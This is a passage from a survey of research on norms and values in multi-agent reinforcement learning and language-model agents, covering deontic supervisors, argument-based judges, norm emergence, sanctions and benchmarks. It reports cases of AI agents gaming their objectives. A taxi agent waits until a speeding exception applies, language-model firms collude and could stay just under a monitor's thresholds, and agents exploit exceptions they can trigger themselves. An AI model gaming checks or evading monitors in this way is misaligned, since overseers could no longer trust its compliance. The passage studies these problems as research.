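The neutral settings suggest a different explanation. The equality norms tax every group at 20% to 35%, and taking a similar share from everyone hardly changes relative gaps, as the flat tax in the prisoner's dilemma showed. Wealth evens out because the fund returns similar amounts to rich and poor. But equal shares are the neutral setting for redistribution, so the table credits redistribution only with the effect of departing from equal shares, and credits the tax norm with the rest. Abolishing redistribution on the basis of the table would therefore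 remove nearly all of the equality.

### Indicators and simulated people

Replacing the Gini index with another accepted indicator could also lead a search to different norms. The Palma ratio divides the income of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40%. Suppose that two policies each give ten people a total of 120:

| | Nine people get 10, one gets 30 | Five people get 8, five get 16 |
|---|---|---|
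| Gini index | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Palma ratio | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Lower numbers mean more equality on both indicators. A search using the Gini index would select the first policy, and one using the Palma ratio would select the second. Montes and Sierra make the designer responsible for choosing the indicator and suggest that future methods should help turn a value into a formula.

Simulation can still be informative when the indicator matches the question. Osman describes a study of aporophobia, the fear and rejection of poor people. Experts classified policies as aporophobic or not, and in a simulation the aporophobic ones led to greater inequality. The labels and the measured outcome came from separate sources, so the results could have contradicted the experts' concerns.

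Even a well-chosen indicator cannot correct for unrealistic agents. In the tax society, evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, so a higher fine takes more money from those caught but never persuades anyone to pay. One of the winning sets of norms taxes a group at 79%, but this doesn't turn honest agents into evaders or reduce what they earn. Montes and Sierra left out such decisions to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to change with the mix of agents. If fines did deter evasion, a set of norms could leave no evaders, and the fairness score, which is calculated as a share of the evaders, would be undefined.

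## Agents that reason about norms

In Montes and Sierra's tax society, the simulation applies the norms, so the agents never have to work out what a norm requires. Agents in a hospital or on a road must work this out, because most norms there apply only in some situations and have exceptions. Several research groups therefore pair an agent that learns the task with a program that reasons from explicit norms to determine which behaviour is allowed.

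### Rules that yield to exceptions

Many agents that reason about norms use deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. An act is prohibited if the agent is obliged not to do it, and permitted if no obligation rules it out.

In classical logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, which makes exceptions awkward to express. A defeasible rule, by contrast, holds only until something overrides it. Suppose a hospital robot has two rules:

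- **Rule:** at night, do not enter a patient's room.
- **Exception:** if the patient's alarm is sounding, entering is permitted.

At night, if no alarm sounds, the reasoner concludes that the robot must stay out. If the alarm sounds, the exception blocks that conclusion, and the robot may enter but doesn't have to. To make entry obligatory, the designer would add a rule that requires it when the alarm sounds and rank that rule above the night rule. If the night rule were strict instead of defeasible, the robot would have to stay out even if the alarm sounded.

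Some obligations apply only when an agent violates another one. In the textbook example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Safety methods that treat every rule as a hard constraint have trouble with such obligations because they cannot specify what an agent should do after a violation.

### A supervisor that filters actions

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) attached a reasoner of this kind to an agent that plays Pac-Man. Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost ends the game, but for a while after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The main norm, which Noothigattu and colleagues had used earlier, is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

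The supervisor goes through four steps before each move:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is edible, and the available moves.
2. It turns this information into logical facts and adds rules that connect the norm to particular moves. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within one step of the cell to the north.
3. A theorem prover derives which moves are prohibited or obligatory.
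4. The supervisor removes the prohibited moves, and the agent's policy picks the best of the rest.

If the norms prohibit every move, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each move is obligatory and computes

score = rules applied − rules overridden.

It then passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy. This method treats all norms as equally important. It also ignores probability, because the rules treat a slim chance of eating a ghost like a certainty.

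The researchers also added a "murder gently" obligation, under which Pac-Man must be standing still if it eats a ghost. In a position where every option risked eating a ghost, the supervisor recommended only standing still, because moving west or east would have broken both rules.

The agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
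|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, none of them blue |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The basic norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The theorem prover took about a millisecond per decision. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor with a different logic and reasoner, which shows that these parts can be replaced.

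Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man is forced to break the basic norm in only two situations, when it is caught between two edible ghosts or in a dead end with one. The supervisor can't steer it away from such traps because it evaluates only the next move.

### How a filter can leave an agent stuck

The norms in the last two rows of the table are too cautious. A rule against entering the areas around the power pellets makes winning impossible, because those areas contain food that Pac-Man must eat to win. A rule to avoid only the power pellets leaves the game winnable, but Pac-Man still lost 86% of the time.

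Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. First, the forbidden cells create new dead ends, where Pac-Man lets a ghost catch it because the norm takes precedence over survival. Second, the policy doesn't account for the norm, so it keeps choosing the blocked direction. When the supervisor removes that option, the next-best action may be to stand still. The same thing happens on the next step, so Pac-Man can stay there until a ghost arrives.

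An agent that encounters the norms during training can take them into account when it plans. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld used the supervisor to punish violations while the agent learned in a smaller maze with one ghost. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024), Neufeld added a count of violations so that the method could handle more kinds of norms.

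Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended the idea to neural networks. They describe in logic when the agent violates each norm, and penalize each violation. They don't reward compliance, because an agent could then prolong an episode to collect more rewards.

They also tested a conflict. One norm obliged Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and a less important one prohibited eating ghosts at all. The best compromise is to eat exactly one. PPO and DQN are two standard learning algorithms:

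| Norms and algorithm | Games in which Pac-Man reached 100 points without eating a ghost | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts, PPO | Not applicable | 0.005 | 89% |
| Both norms, PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| Both norms, DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |

PPO came close to the compromise, but DQN did not. DQN broke the more important norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In at least half of the games, it must have neither eaten a ghost nor reached 100 points, so it satisfied both norms by doing little in the game. When the agents had to learn from images of the game, none learned to handle the conflict.

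### Judges for an energy-sharing community

Rémy Chaput's thesis presents two methods that assign the reasoning to separate judging agents. Both were designed for a simulated smart grid, in which learning agents represent households that produce and consume energy and must decide how to share it. After the learning agents act, the judges evaluate their behaviour, and the evaluations become rewards.

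In LAJIMA, each judge has a moral value and a set of symbolic rules for it, and several judges can assess the same agent from different points of view. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, suggest that such judges can stand in for regulators or other people who are not experts in machine learning. In the simulations, the learning agents adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed. This is evidence that agents can learn from written rules in a community of learners. The simulations don't test whether the rules express the values well, because success was measured by compliance with the rules.

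*AJAR* (2023) replaces the rules with arguments. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, explains how a judge scores an action:

1. It selects the arguments that apply to the current situation. Some support the claim that the action served the value, some oppose it, and neutral ones only attack other arguments.
2. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, and repeats this with what remains.
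3. It counts the accepted arguments for and against the action and computes

score = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against).

If no argument on either side survives, the score is 0.5. For the value of environmental sustainability, the argument "high gas emissions" counts against an action and gives a score of 0 on its own. If the neutral argument "not often activated" also applies, it defeats that argument and the score rises to 0.5.

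People can follow this calculation, but counting arguments is a crude way to weigh them. One weak argument in favour offsets one serious objection. An action with a single supporting argument and no objections already gets the maximum, so the agent gains nothing by choosing a better action.

The system then combines the judges' scores with the task reward into one number, which can hide a conflict. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 from four judges have the same average as four scores of 0.75. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* summarises Chaput's later work, which replaced this step with a process in which agents identify conflicts between values and settle them according to human preferences.

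### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz, who worked on AJAR, objects to treating norms this way because a large enough task reward can then outweigh an obligation. The judges also never respond to each other's arguments. Alcaraz's thesis, defended in March 2026, proposes π-NoCCHIO, an architecture in which models of several stakeholders debate whether a norm applies, and the learner keeps norm violations separate from its task reward.

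The main example is a self-driving taxi. One norm prohibits stopping on the road. The taxi company's model adds an exception for taxis, and the law enforcement model adds the argument that this exception does not apply if there is a parking space nearby. If the taxi stops on the road beside a nearly empty car park, the parking argument defeats the exception, so the prohibition stands and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

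The agent learns two estimates for every action, one for future task reward and one for future violations. It applies a strict ranking, with avoiding violations first and task reward second. Suppose a customer is waiting by the road:

| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violation signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
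| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Because it has learned to predict norm violations, it can accept a small violation now to avoid several later, which a supervisor that judges only the next move cannot do. After training, the taxi no longer needs the stakeholders' models, so these can stay private. Investigators could reconnect the models after an accident to find out which norms applied.

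Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid with a single taxi and three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 points, close to the maximum of 79, without a violation. It also obeyed the speed limit when a simulated operator switched off the limit's exceptions. On another map, a version that tolerated one violation took a short cut across the pavement, while the strict version did not.

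In the thesis, Alcaraz recommends not discounting future violations when episodes have a fixed length, but departs from this advice in the tests, reporting a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, a violation 59 steps ahead counts only 0.55 times as much as an immediate one, which gives the agent a reason to postpone violations.

### Waiting until a norm no longer applies

In one version of the taxi test, the agent lost no points for time spent without a passenger. The rules counted a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and late taxis were allowed to break the speed limit. So the agent learned to wait until evening, pick up its passenger and speed.

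Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking. The taxi committed no violations, so counting violations would show perfect compliance. The DQN agent is arguably another case, since in about half of its games it avoided the situation in which it would have been required to eat a ghost.

An agent may exploit an exception to a norm if it can trigger the exception itself. Neufeld and colleagues tested such an exception in Pac-Man, where eating one ghost lifted the ban on eating others for the rest of the game. The agent broke the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the plain ban. They think the extra rewards taught it to get into positions where it had to eat a ghost. That is plausible, but the exception allowed most of the extra ghosts to be eaten, and the rise in violations is small enough that it could be due to chance.

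Alcaraz doubts that writing the norms more carefully would be enough, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in software. It would also require the agent's state to record more information. For example, a taxi that is late because of an accident has done nothing wrong, so a better exception would depend on why the taxi is late. The thesis proposes ways to mitigate the problem and compares them in small test environments. The environments differ in whether the agent or something else triggers the exception, and in whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists.

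### Agents that may choose to break a norm

The Pac-Man supervisor enforces a norm even when this means losing the game. In other designs, agents decide whether to comply. Alcaraz surveys these designs, which include agents by Castelfranchi and colleagues that recognise norms and can deliberately violate them. Later agents compare the gain from a violation with the likely sanction.

In *Elessar* (2020), Nirav Ajmeri and colleagues describe personal agents that use people's values to decide whether to follow a norm. The agents act for users in social situations, such as when choosing who may see a user's location. Friends may expect each other to share where they are, but sharing could also reveal the location of a companion who values privacy. The agent considers the value preferences of its user and of the other people affected. It compares the options with a decision method called VIKOR,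 which balances the group's total satisfaction against the loss of the person who fares worst. If withholding the location ranks highest, the agent breaks the norm of sharing it.

This can correct a norm that its authors didn't fully think through, without anyone having to write an exception. But the agent needs to know what the other people value, and those people can no longer rely on the agent to follow the norm. For a speed limit, that loss of predictability could be worse than an occasional pointless delay.

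### Writing and revising the rules

Explicit norms are easiest to revise when they are stored outside the learner, because a designer can edit the supervisor's list of norms while the agent is running. In an early test, Neufeld and colleagues found from the supervisor's log that Pac-Man had eaten a blue ghost after both moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, a case the norms didn't cover. They added a rule against entering such cells, and the problem disappeared.

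Revising norms takes more computing when the agent has learned them. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five agents on each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so one set of norms could need about 2,500 hours of computing. Alcaraz's operator can switch a known norm on or off immediately, but a new norm requires more training.

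The human-readable explanations also cover only the norms. The supervisor's log shows why moving north was prohibited, but not why the policy had led Pac-Man into a trap.

Writing the rules takes work even in Pac-Man. For the norm "Do not eat ghosts", the supervisor needed further rules for each direction and position, up to about 50 at a time. Varys and colleagues accept that hand-written norms work in the game but argue that the number of values and norms grows too quickly in realistic environments.

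Learning can replace some of this work. Dargasz's robot learns its rules from a judge's corrections. Alcaraz's ARIA algorithm extracts the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments, but someone must still identify the norm first. Automatic methods that rely on observation may miss a prohibition that everyone obeys because, as Arnold and colleagues point out, it may leave no trace in behaviour. Alcaraz notes that agents learning by trial and error have to break norms to discover them.

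## Keeping norms and values in step across a society of agents

A norm that suits a community today may not suit it next year, because members join and leave, some change their minds, and the circumstances that justified the norm can pass. For example, a rule that train passengers must wear masks protects people during a pandemic but is mostly a nuisance afterwards. Anyone who runs a system for long therefore has to keep its norms in step with its members' values as both change.

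### Value-norm equilibrium

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers systems made up of people, organisations and the artificial agents that act for them. It treats each person or organisation (the principal) and its agent as one actor. The agent represents the principal's values, and the principal remains accountable for what the agent does. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when the actors' values and the system's norms are aligned, so that actors can act in ways that satisfy both. Otherwise, an actor may have to choose between breaking a norm and going against its values.

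This differs from a Nash equilibrium, which concerns what agents do. For example, suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma both value cooperation and live under a norm against defecting. Their values and norms match, but each may still defect for fear that the other will.

A system can be out of equilibrium because its members rank values differently, because they don't know their own priorities until they have to act on them, or because the norms ignore some members' priorities. Ajmeri and colleagues think a system can work well near equilibrium, and they don't expect a perfect match. They also think some disobedience may even be desirable.

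The paper is a research proposal published in a conference track for speculative ideas. It contains no algorithm or experiment, and it does not define the measures it calls for.

### Detecting a mismatch

Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate the kinds of mismatch with examples from a pandemic:

| Mismatch between | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's actions and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious objections |
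| A person's actions and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for people who object to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

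A system that only counted violations would detect the second and last cases but could miss the others, because it couldn't distinguish people who obey a rule they object to from people who support it.

The proposal is therefore to watch for other signs too, such as open objections, falling trust in institutions and emotional reactions to enforcement. A pattern of violations suggests a problem with the norm, though a single violation may be noise. Actors could also test a norm by deliberately breaking it in a low-risk way that serves a value, and explaining why.

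Ajmeri and colleagues want to combine these signs into indices for individuals, groups and trends over time, partly to distinguish willing compliance from fear of sanctions. Suppose that 90 of 100 passengers on one railway wear masks, 40 of them only to avoid a fine, while 80 of 100 on another wear them, all willingly. The first railway has the higher compliance rate, but it could fall to 50% if inspectors stopped issuing fines.

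Whoever designs a group index would also have to choose between focusing on the average member and the worst-off one, the same choice that arises in formulas for combining value systems. Ajmeri and colleagues ask for indices that account for diversity but leave this choice open.

They also want to find two kinds of tipping point. In the first, a change in values forces a change in norms, for example when members lose confidence that an organisation can keep them safe and stop following its rules. In the second, a successful norm permanently changes what members value. The pace of change also matters, because norms lose their relevance if they change too slowly, and people can't coordinate if they change too fast.

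### Changing the rules or changing the members

An organisation can reduce a mismatch between norms and values by revising its norms. In the proposed process, the indices help identify the norm causing the problem, and a search suggests changes to its conditions, sanctions or priority. The search could use a simulation like Montes and Sierra's tax society. The organisation then chooses among the suggested changes based on its members' preferences, through voting or structured argument.

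The other way to keep norms and values in step is value reflection, in which an actor re-examines its own priorities. An agent might do this after repeatedly failing to find a policy that satisfies both its values and the norms. It would reconsider the order and strength of its values, ask its principal where necessary, and apply the result to its decisions. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that without reflection, an organisation would have to keep rewriting its norms to suit passing demands, or make them ever more rigid and complex.

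A mismatch between an organisation's norms and its members' values shrinks just as much when the members come to accept a bad norm as when the organisation repeals it. Suppose an employer reads all its workers' messages. It could stop, or it could convince them that privacy doesn't matter much. An index that measured only the fit between norms and values would score both solutions equally, and the employer has a reason to prefer the second because it could keep reading the messages.

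Influencing people's values isn't always wrong. People revise their values through argument and experience, and a good law can make them notice a harm they used to ignore. But people need to know when someone is trying to persuade them, and to be able to refuse. Ajmeri and colleagues say that reflection should keep people involved and preserve autonomy and pluralism. They also write about influencing members' values and exploiting tipping points, without saying who may do so or how a member could object.

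An artificial agent is supposed to hold its principal's values. If it adjusted them to the organisation's norms without asking, it would no longer represent the person it acts for.

### Norms that nobody designed

Many norms arise without an organisation to write them. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) covers 39 studies of how this happens. It describes a life cycle in which a norm appears, spreads and becomes part of members' habits. Members may later forget or transform it.

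The simplest mechanism is learning by interaction. Suppose drivers meet at random, and each gains 1 point if both keep to the same side of the road and loses 1 if they don't. If 60% happen to keep right, keeping right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and keeping left earns −0.2. Drivers learn to keep right, and as the majority grows, so does the difference in reward between the two sides. If 60% had started on the left, the same process would have produced the opposite norm.

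Imitation can speed up the spread of norms. In several of the models, agents copy role models chosen for their success or reputation. Norms also spread faster through a network when few steps separate any two agents and when some agents have very many contacts. Closely knit groups can settle on their own norms and block a common one. One method deals with this by adding links between the groups.

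Sanctions, including informal ones such as disapproval or a damaged reputation, can maintain a norm that agents would otherwise gain by breaking. But punishing takes effort, and each agent would rather leave it to others. Some models therefore add a meta-norm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. The original version required agents to see every violation and every punishment, so in later models agents punish only what they observe directly.

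None of these mechanisms favours good norms. Suppose that two drivers who take turns at a junction get 2 points each, two who push in get 1 each, and a mixed pair gets nothing. If a share s of drivers take turns, taking turns earns 2s on average and pushing in earns 1 − s, so taking turns is better only if s exceeds one third. In a city where 80% push in, a newcomer earns 0.8 on average by pushing in and 0.4 by taking turns, so the newcomer learns to push in, even though everybody would be better off if all drivers took turns.

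Cordova and colleagues note that norms can lose legitimacy where a society's values are fragmented, but their table of influences lists only four works that model values. They also dropped 29 papers for having too few citations per year, which favours established ideas. Research on language models is less developed. According to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), researchers have not sufficiently explored how societies of these agents develop norms on their own.

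### An arbitrary taboo that helped

Even a pointless norm can be useful for a time. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents to gather berries, with eight playing in each episode. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, reduces the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and is unlikely to work out which one poisoned it.

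The agents can also fire a punishing beam. This normally costs the agent that fires it 20 points and the target 35. If the target has eaten a taboo berry, it changes colour in the eyes of the others, and the agent that punishes it gains 15 points instead. The experiment had three conditions:

- **No rules:** no berry is taboo.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

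Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did under either set of taboos, because punishment follows the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects do. Apart from those effects, eating a taboo berry raises an agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment is below 4 in 35, or about 11%. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, but the group makes up that loss if the punishment keeps agents from eating seven berries while poisoned.

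Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the extra taboo significantly raised the group's total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth. Only the results for the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

The researchers explain the benefit of a second taboo by the order in which agents learn. Punishing takes the same skills whichever berry the target ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Once agents punish reliably, others learn to avoid the forbidden berries, including the poisonous one. The researchers tested this by placing single agents in a room with only one object. Those trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry.

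The researchers built in both the taboos and the reward for punishing violations, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent either taboo or punish without a reward. It also doesn't show that communities should add pointless rules, since the harmless taboo helped only alongside a useful one, and only for part of the training. On its own, it would have protected nobody, and the group would have lost points with every punishment. The agents would still have had the same reason to enforce it, because the reward for punishing was the same whether or not a taboo was useful.

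A community's norm can be stable and well enforced without being worth copying. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots trained on existing norms may preserve outdated ones. For example, one technique uses children's stories to teach acceptable behaviour, but even stories from ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped.

### When levels of value conflict

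An agent may also belong to several nested communities. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts values into three levels, with higher levels constraining lower ones. The macro level contains universal ethical principles, the meso level the values of nations, cultures and industries, and the micro level those of a particular organisation. It explicitly leaves out individuals' values, so a single person or agent has no level of its own.

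An example from Tzeng and Dignum shows why that omission matters. A manager tells an employee who values honesty to withhold information from a client during negotiations, and a virtual assistant has to help the employee. Suppose first that the information concerns a dangerous fault in the product. Safety law and the universal duty to avoid harm both require a warning, and these higher levels override the company's instruction, so the assistant should warn the client.

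Now suppose the information is the lowest price the company would accept. Neither law nor trade custom requires a seller to reveal it. Universal honesty rules out lying about the price but arguably allows silence, so the three levels together permit the manager's instruction. The employee may still feel that silence is dishonest, but the scheme gives that view no weight.

Tzeng and Dignum treat such a case as a short-term compromise because they judge behaviour over longer periods. An assistant that followed this idea would keep the price confidential, refuse to state a false one, and help the employee be open with the client after the negotiations.

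### Sanctions against collusion

Experiments have begun to test whether group-level rules can change how groups of language models behave. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of simulated firms that each produced two goods. Every round, a language model chose each firm's quantities, and larger quantities lowered the price. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could avoid competing by each specialising in a different good.

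The study compared firms under no rules, firms whose instructions included a written ban on collusion, and firms under enforced sanctions. In the last condition, a program watched for signs of collusion and could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could recover their good standing by competing again. There were 90 runs per condition, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs. Collusion was scored from 0 to 4:

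| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. Sanctions reduced the average score for every model and every pair.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the design with a simple condition. Sanctions deter a firm that cares only about profit if

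probability of a sanction × loss from the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion.

Suppose a firm earns 100 by competing and 130 by colluding. A fine of 35% of the 130 is 45.5, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine is at least 66%. At the 75% rate, a chance of 31% is enough.

The firms often broke the rules anyway. The program imposed 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so it kept collusion down by repeated correction more than by the threat alone. It also judged the firms on specialisation and market concentration, which are the two measures that determine the collusion score. A firm that learned to stay just below the program's thresholds would improve its score even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The firms under sanctions also received a notice about their status every round, so the results don't separate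 the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

In Ajmeri and colleagues' terms, this is compliance through fear of sanctions. Nothing suggests the firms came to value fair competition, and they might well have resumed colluding if the monitoring had stopped.

### Laws that agents write for themselves

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents make the rules. Five language-model agents share GovSim, a simulated fishery that collapses if they overfish it. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round for 12 rounds. After every harvest, the agents can propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and can limit catches, move resources or exile a member.

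Rehm ran each condition 40 times, with eight different models. A run counted as a success if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Fish supply | Successes without laws | Successes with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement with plentiful fish is promising but uncertain, because its p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons. Laws made no significant difference when fish were scarce.

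In the harshest setting, letting the models reason at length before they acted raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did starting the community with a treasury of 100 units. The benefit from reasoning is unexpected, because *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in games where players contribute to a common fund.

The two success rates are equal, but all 11 successful communities in the reasoning condition had exiled members, which doesn't count as starvation. With the treasury, ten of the 11 successful communities kept all five members. In this setting the lake could eventually sustain a harvest of only 28 units per round, 7 short of what five agents need. A treasury of 100 could cover that gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. The agents still had to restrain their fishing and pass a law to share out the treasury, and most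 communities failed.

Rehm attributes many of the failures without a treasury to voting. Across the three fish supplies, laws that named a member for exile made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed. The voters may have had good reason to reject them. A harvest of 28 units feeds four agents, so one timely exile could have been enough. Yet in the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 exile proposals would have removed at least two members. If the lake was already depleted, more than one exile might have been required.

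The wording of a ballot strongly affected the vote. Rehm had the models vote again on different versions of one law from the simulation. When the preview named the agent whom the law would exile immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the exile would happen only in a later round and the preview named nobody, support rose to 54.7%. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two thirds of their explanations mentioned the exile.

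In another set of ballots, Rehm added one sentence to the instructions. When fish were too scarce for everyone, agents accepted their own exile in 34% of votes without the addition, 91% after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5% after advice to act in their own interest. They reported ethical concerns on more than 90% of ballots whatever the sentence was. These votes had no consequences, and agents might behave differently in a live game. But if one sentence can change their priorities this much, whoever writes the instructions can align the agents' values with an exile law without changing the law, and an index of value-norm mismatch would record that as an improvement.

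## Benchmarks in simulated worlds

Rehm judged simulated fishing communities by whether they survived, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored simulated firms for collusion. Each measure suits its own simulation, but the two results can't show whether laws or fines work better. Comparing methods requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that different teams can use to test their agents.

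### What researchers measure

Most studies report at least one of four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moral return | Total moral reward in an episode | Mistakes in the moral reward itself |
| Violation count | Broken norms, or episodes with at least one | Good deeds left undone |
| Task cost | Task return lost compared with an agent trained only on the task | Who bears the loss |
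| Group outcomes | Total return, equality, the worst-off agent's return, sustainability | How the agents brought the outcome about |

The rule-following agents that sought out defectors earned high moral returns while their partners exploited them. Tennant and colleagues advise researchers to measure outcomes that the agents' reward did not include, because reward hacking may otherwise go unnoticed. Averaging any of these measures can also hide a few very bad episodes, as the tests in Craftax showed.

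Many studies of groups use measures that Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced. Efficiency is the group's total return, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a group that exhausts its food early scores low. Peace is the number of agents that no other agent has temporarily knocked out of the game. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adds the return of the worst-off agent.

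Here are three invented groups of four agents that gather apples for up to 100 steps:

| Group | Apples per agent | Total | Equality | Worst-off agent | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds back | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| One agent keeps knocking out the others | 34, 2, 2, 2 | 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 50 |
| Everyone rushes | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Total return and sustainability can be high whether agents show restraint or some bully others, so a study also needs to report equality to distinguish these cases. Equality alone isn't enough, because agents can also fare equally when they all rush to harvest and ruin the orchard.

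The result also depends on how often researchers measure it. Tennant and colleagues calculate equality and the lower payoff in every round and add up the results. If two agents in the prisoner's dilemma take turns exploiting each other, with payoffs of 4 and 1, then 1 and 4, each has 5 points after two rounds, compared with 4 if both had always defected. But the lower payoffs add up to 2 when the agents take turns and 4 when both defect, and the equality scores add up to 0.8 and 2 respectively. Mutual defection therefore scores higher on both round-by-round measures, although it leaves both agents with fewer points.

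### A separate world for almost every method

Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed research on machine ethics and reinforcement learning and found that very few teams shared a test setting. Researchers generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics rather than with a rival method. Such a comparison can show that a moral reward has some effect, but not that it works better than a norm or a cap.

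The review sorts 34 papers by the type of example they used. Ten involved moving through an environment with conflicting goals or values. Four of these used the public civility game, all from the team that invented it, and two others used the version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is wrong. Seven papers were about sharing resources fairly, the only kind of example that Vishwanath and colleagues thought had caught on. Just two papers used fairly sophisticated simulations, one of a smart grid and one of a financial market.

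Some examples had little to do with ethics. In one, a robot chef learned to cook the meals its owner liked. Others marked certain cells of a grid as forbidden, which would test any kind of constraint equally well.

Later authors made the same complaint. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) found few environments designed mainly to test ethics, among them the Ethical Gathering Game and a simulated smart grid. Dargasz also found no set of benchmarks for comparing moral agents, and built the bridge world to test her own. She argues that a good test should include moral goals, such as rescuing someone, as well as prohibitions, because an agent that stands still can satisfy every prohibition.

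### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test for agents that must follow ranked norms. It has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The agent must reach a goal square, and it can walk, pull levers that redirect trolleys, and push people, animals or robots. By default it earns 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step and 100 if it comes to harm.

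A norm in MoralityGym has four parts:

- a label for the behaviour or outcome in question, such as "personal harm";
- a function that measures, from 0 to 1, how far the agent's policy shows it;
- a priority, which no two norms may share;
- a mark for whether the norm requires or prohibits it.

An agent's score for a required norm is the function's value, and its score for a prohibited norm is 1 minus that value. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for all the norms. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

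(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

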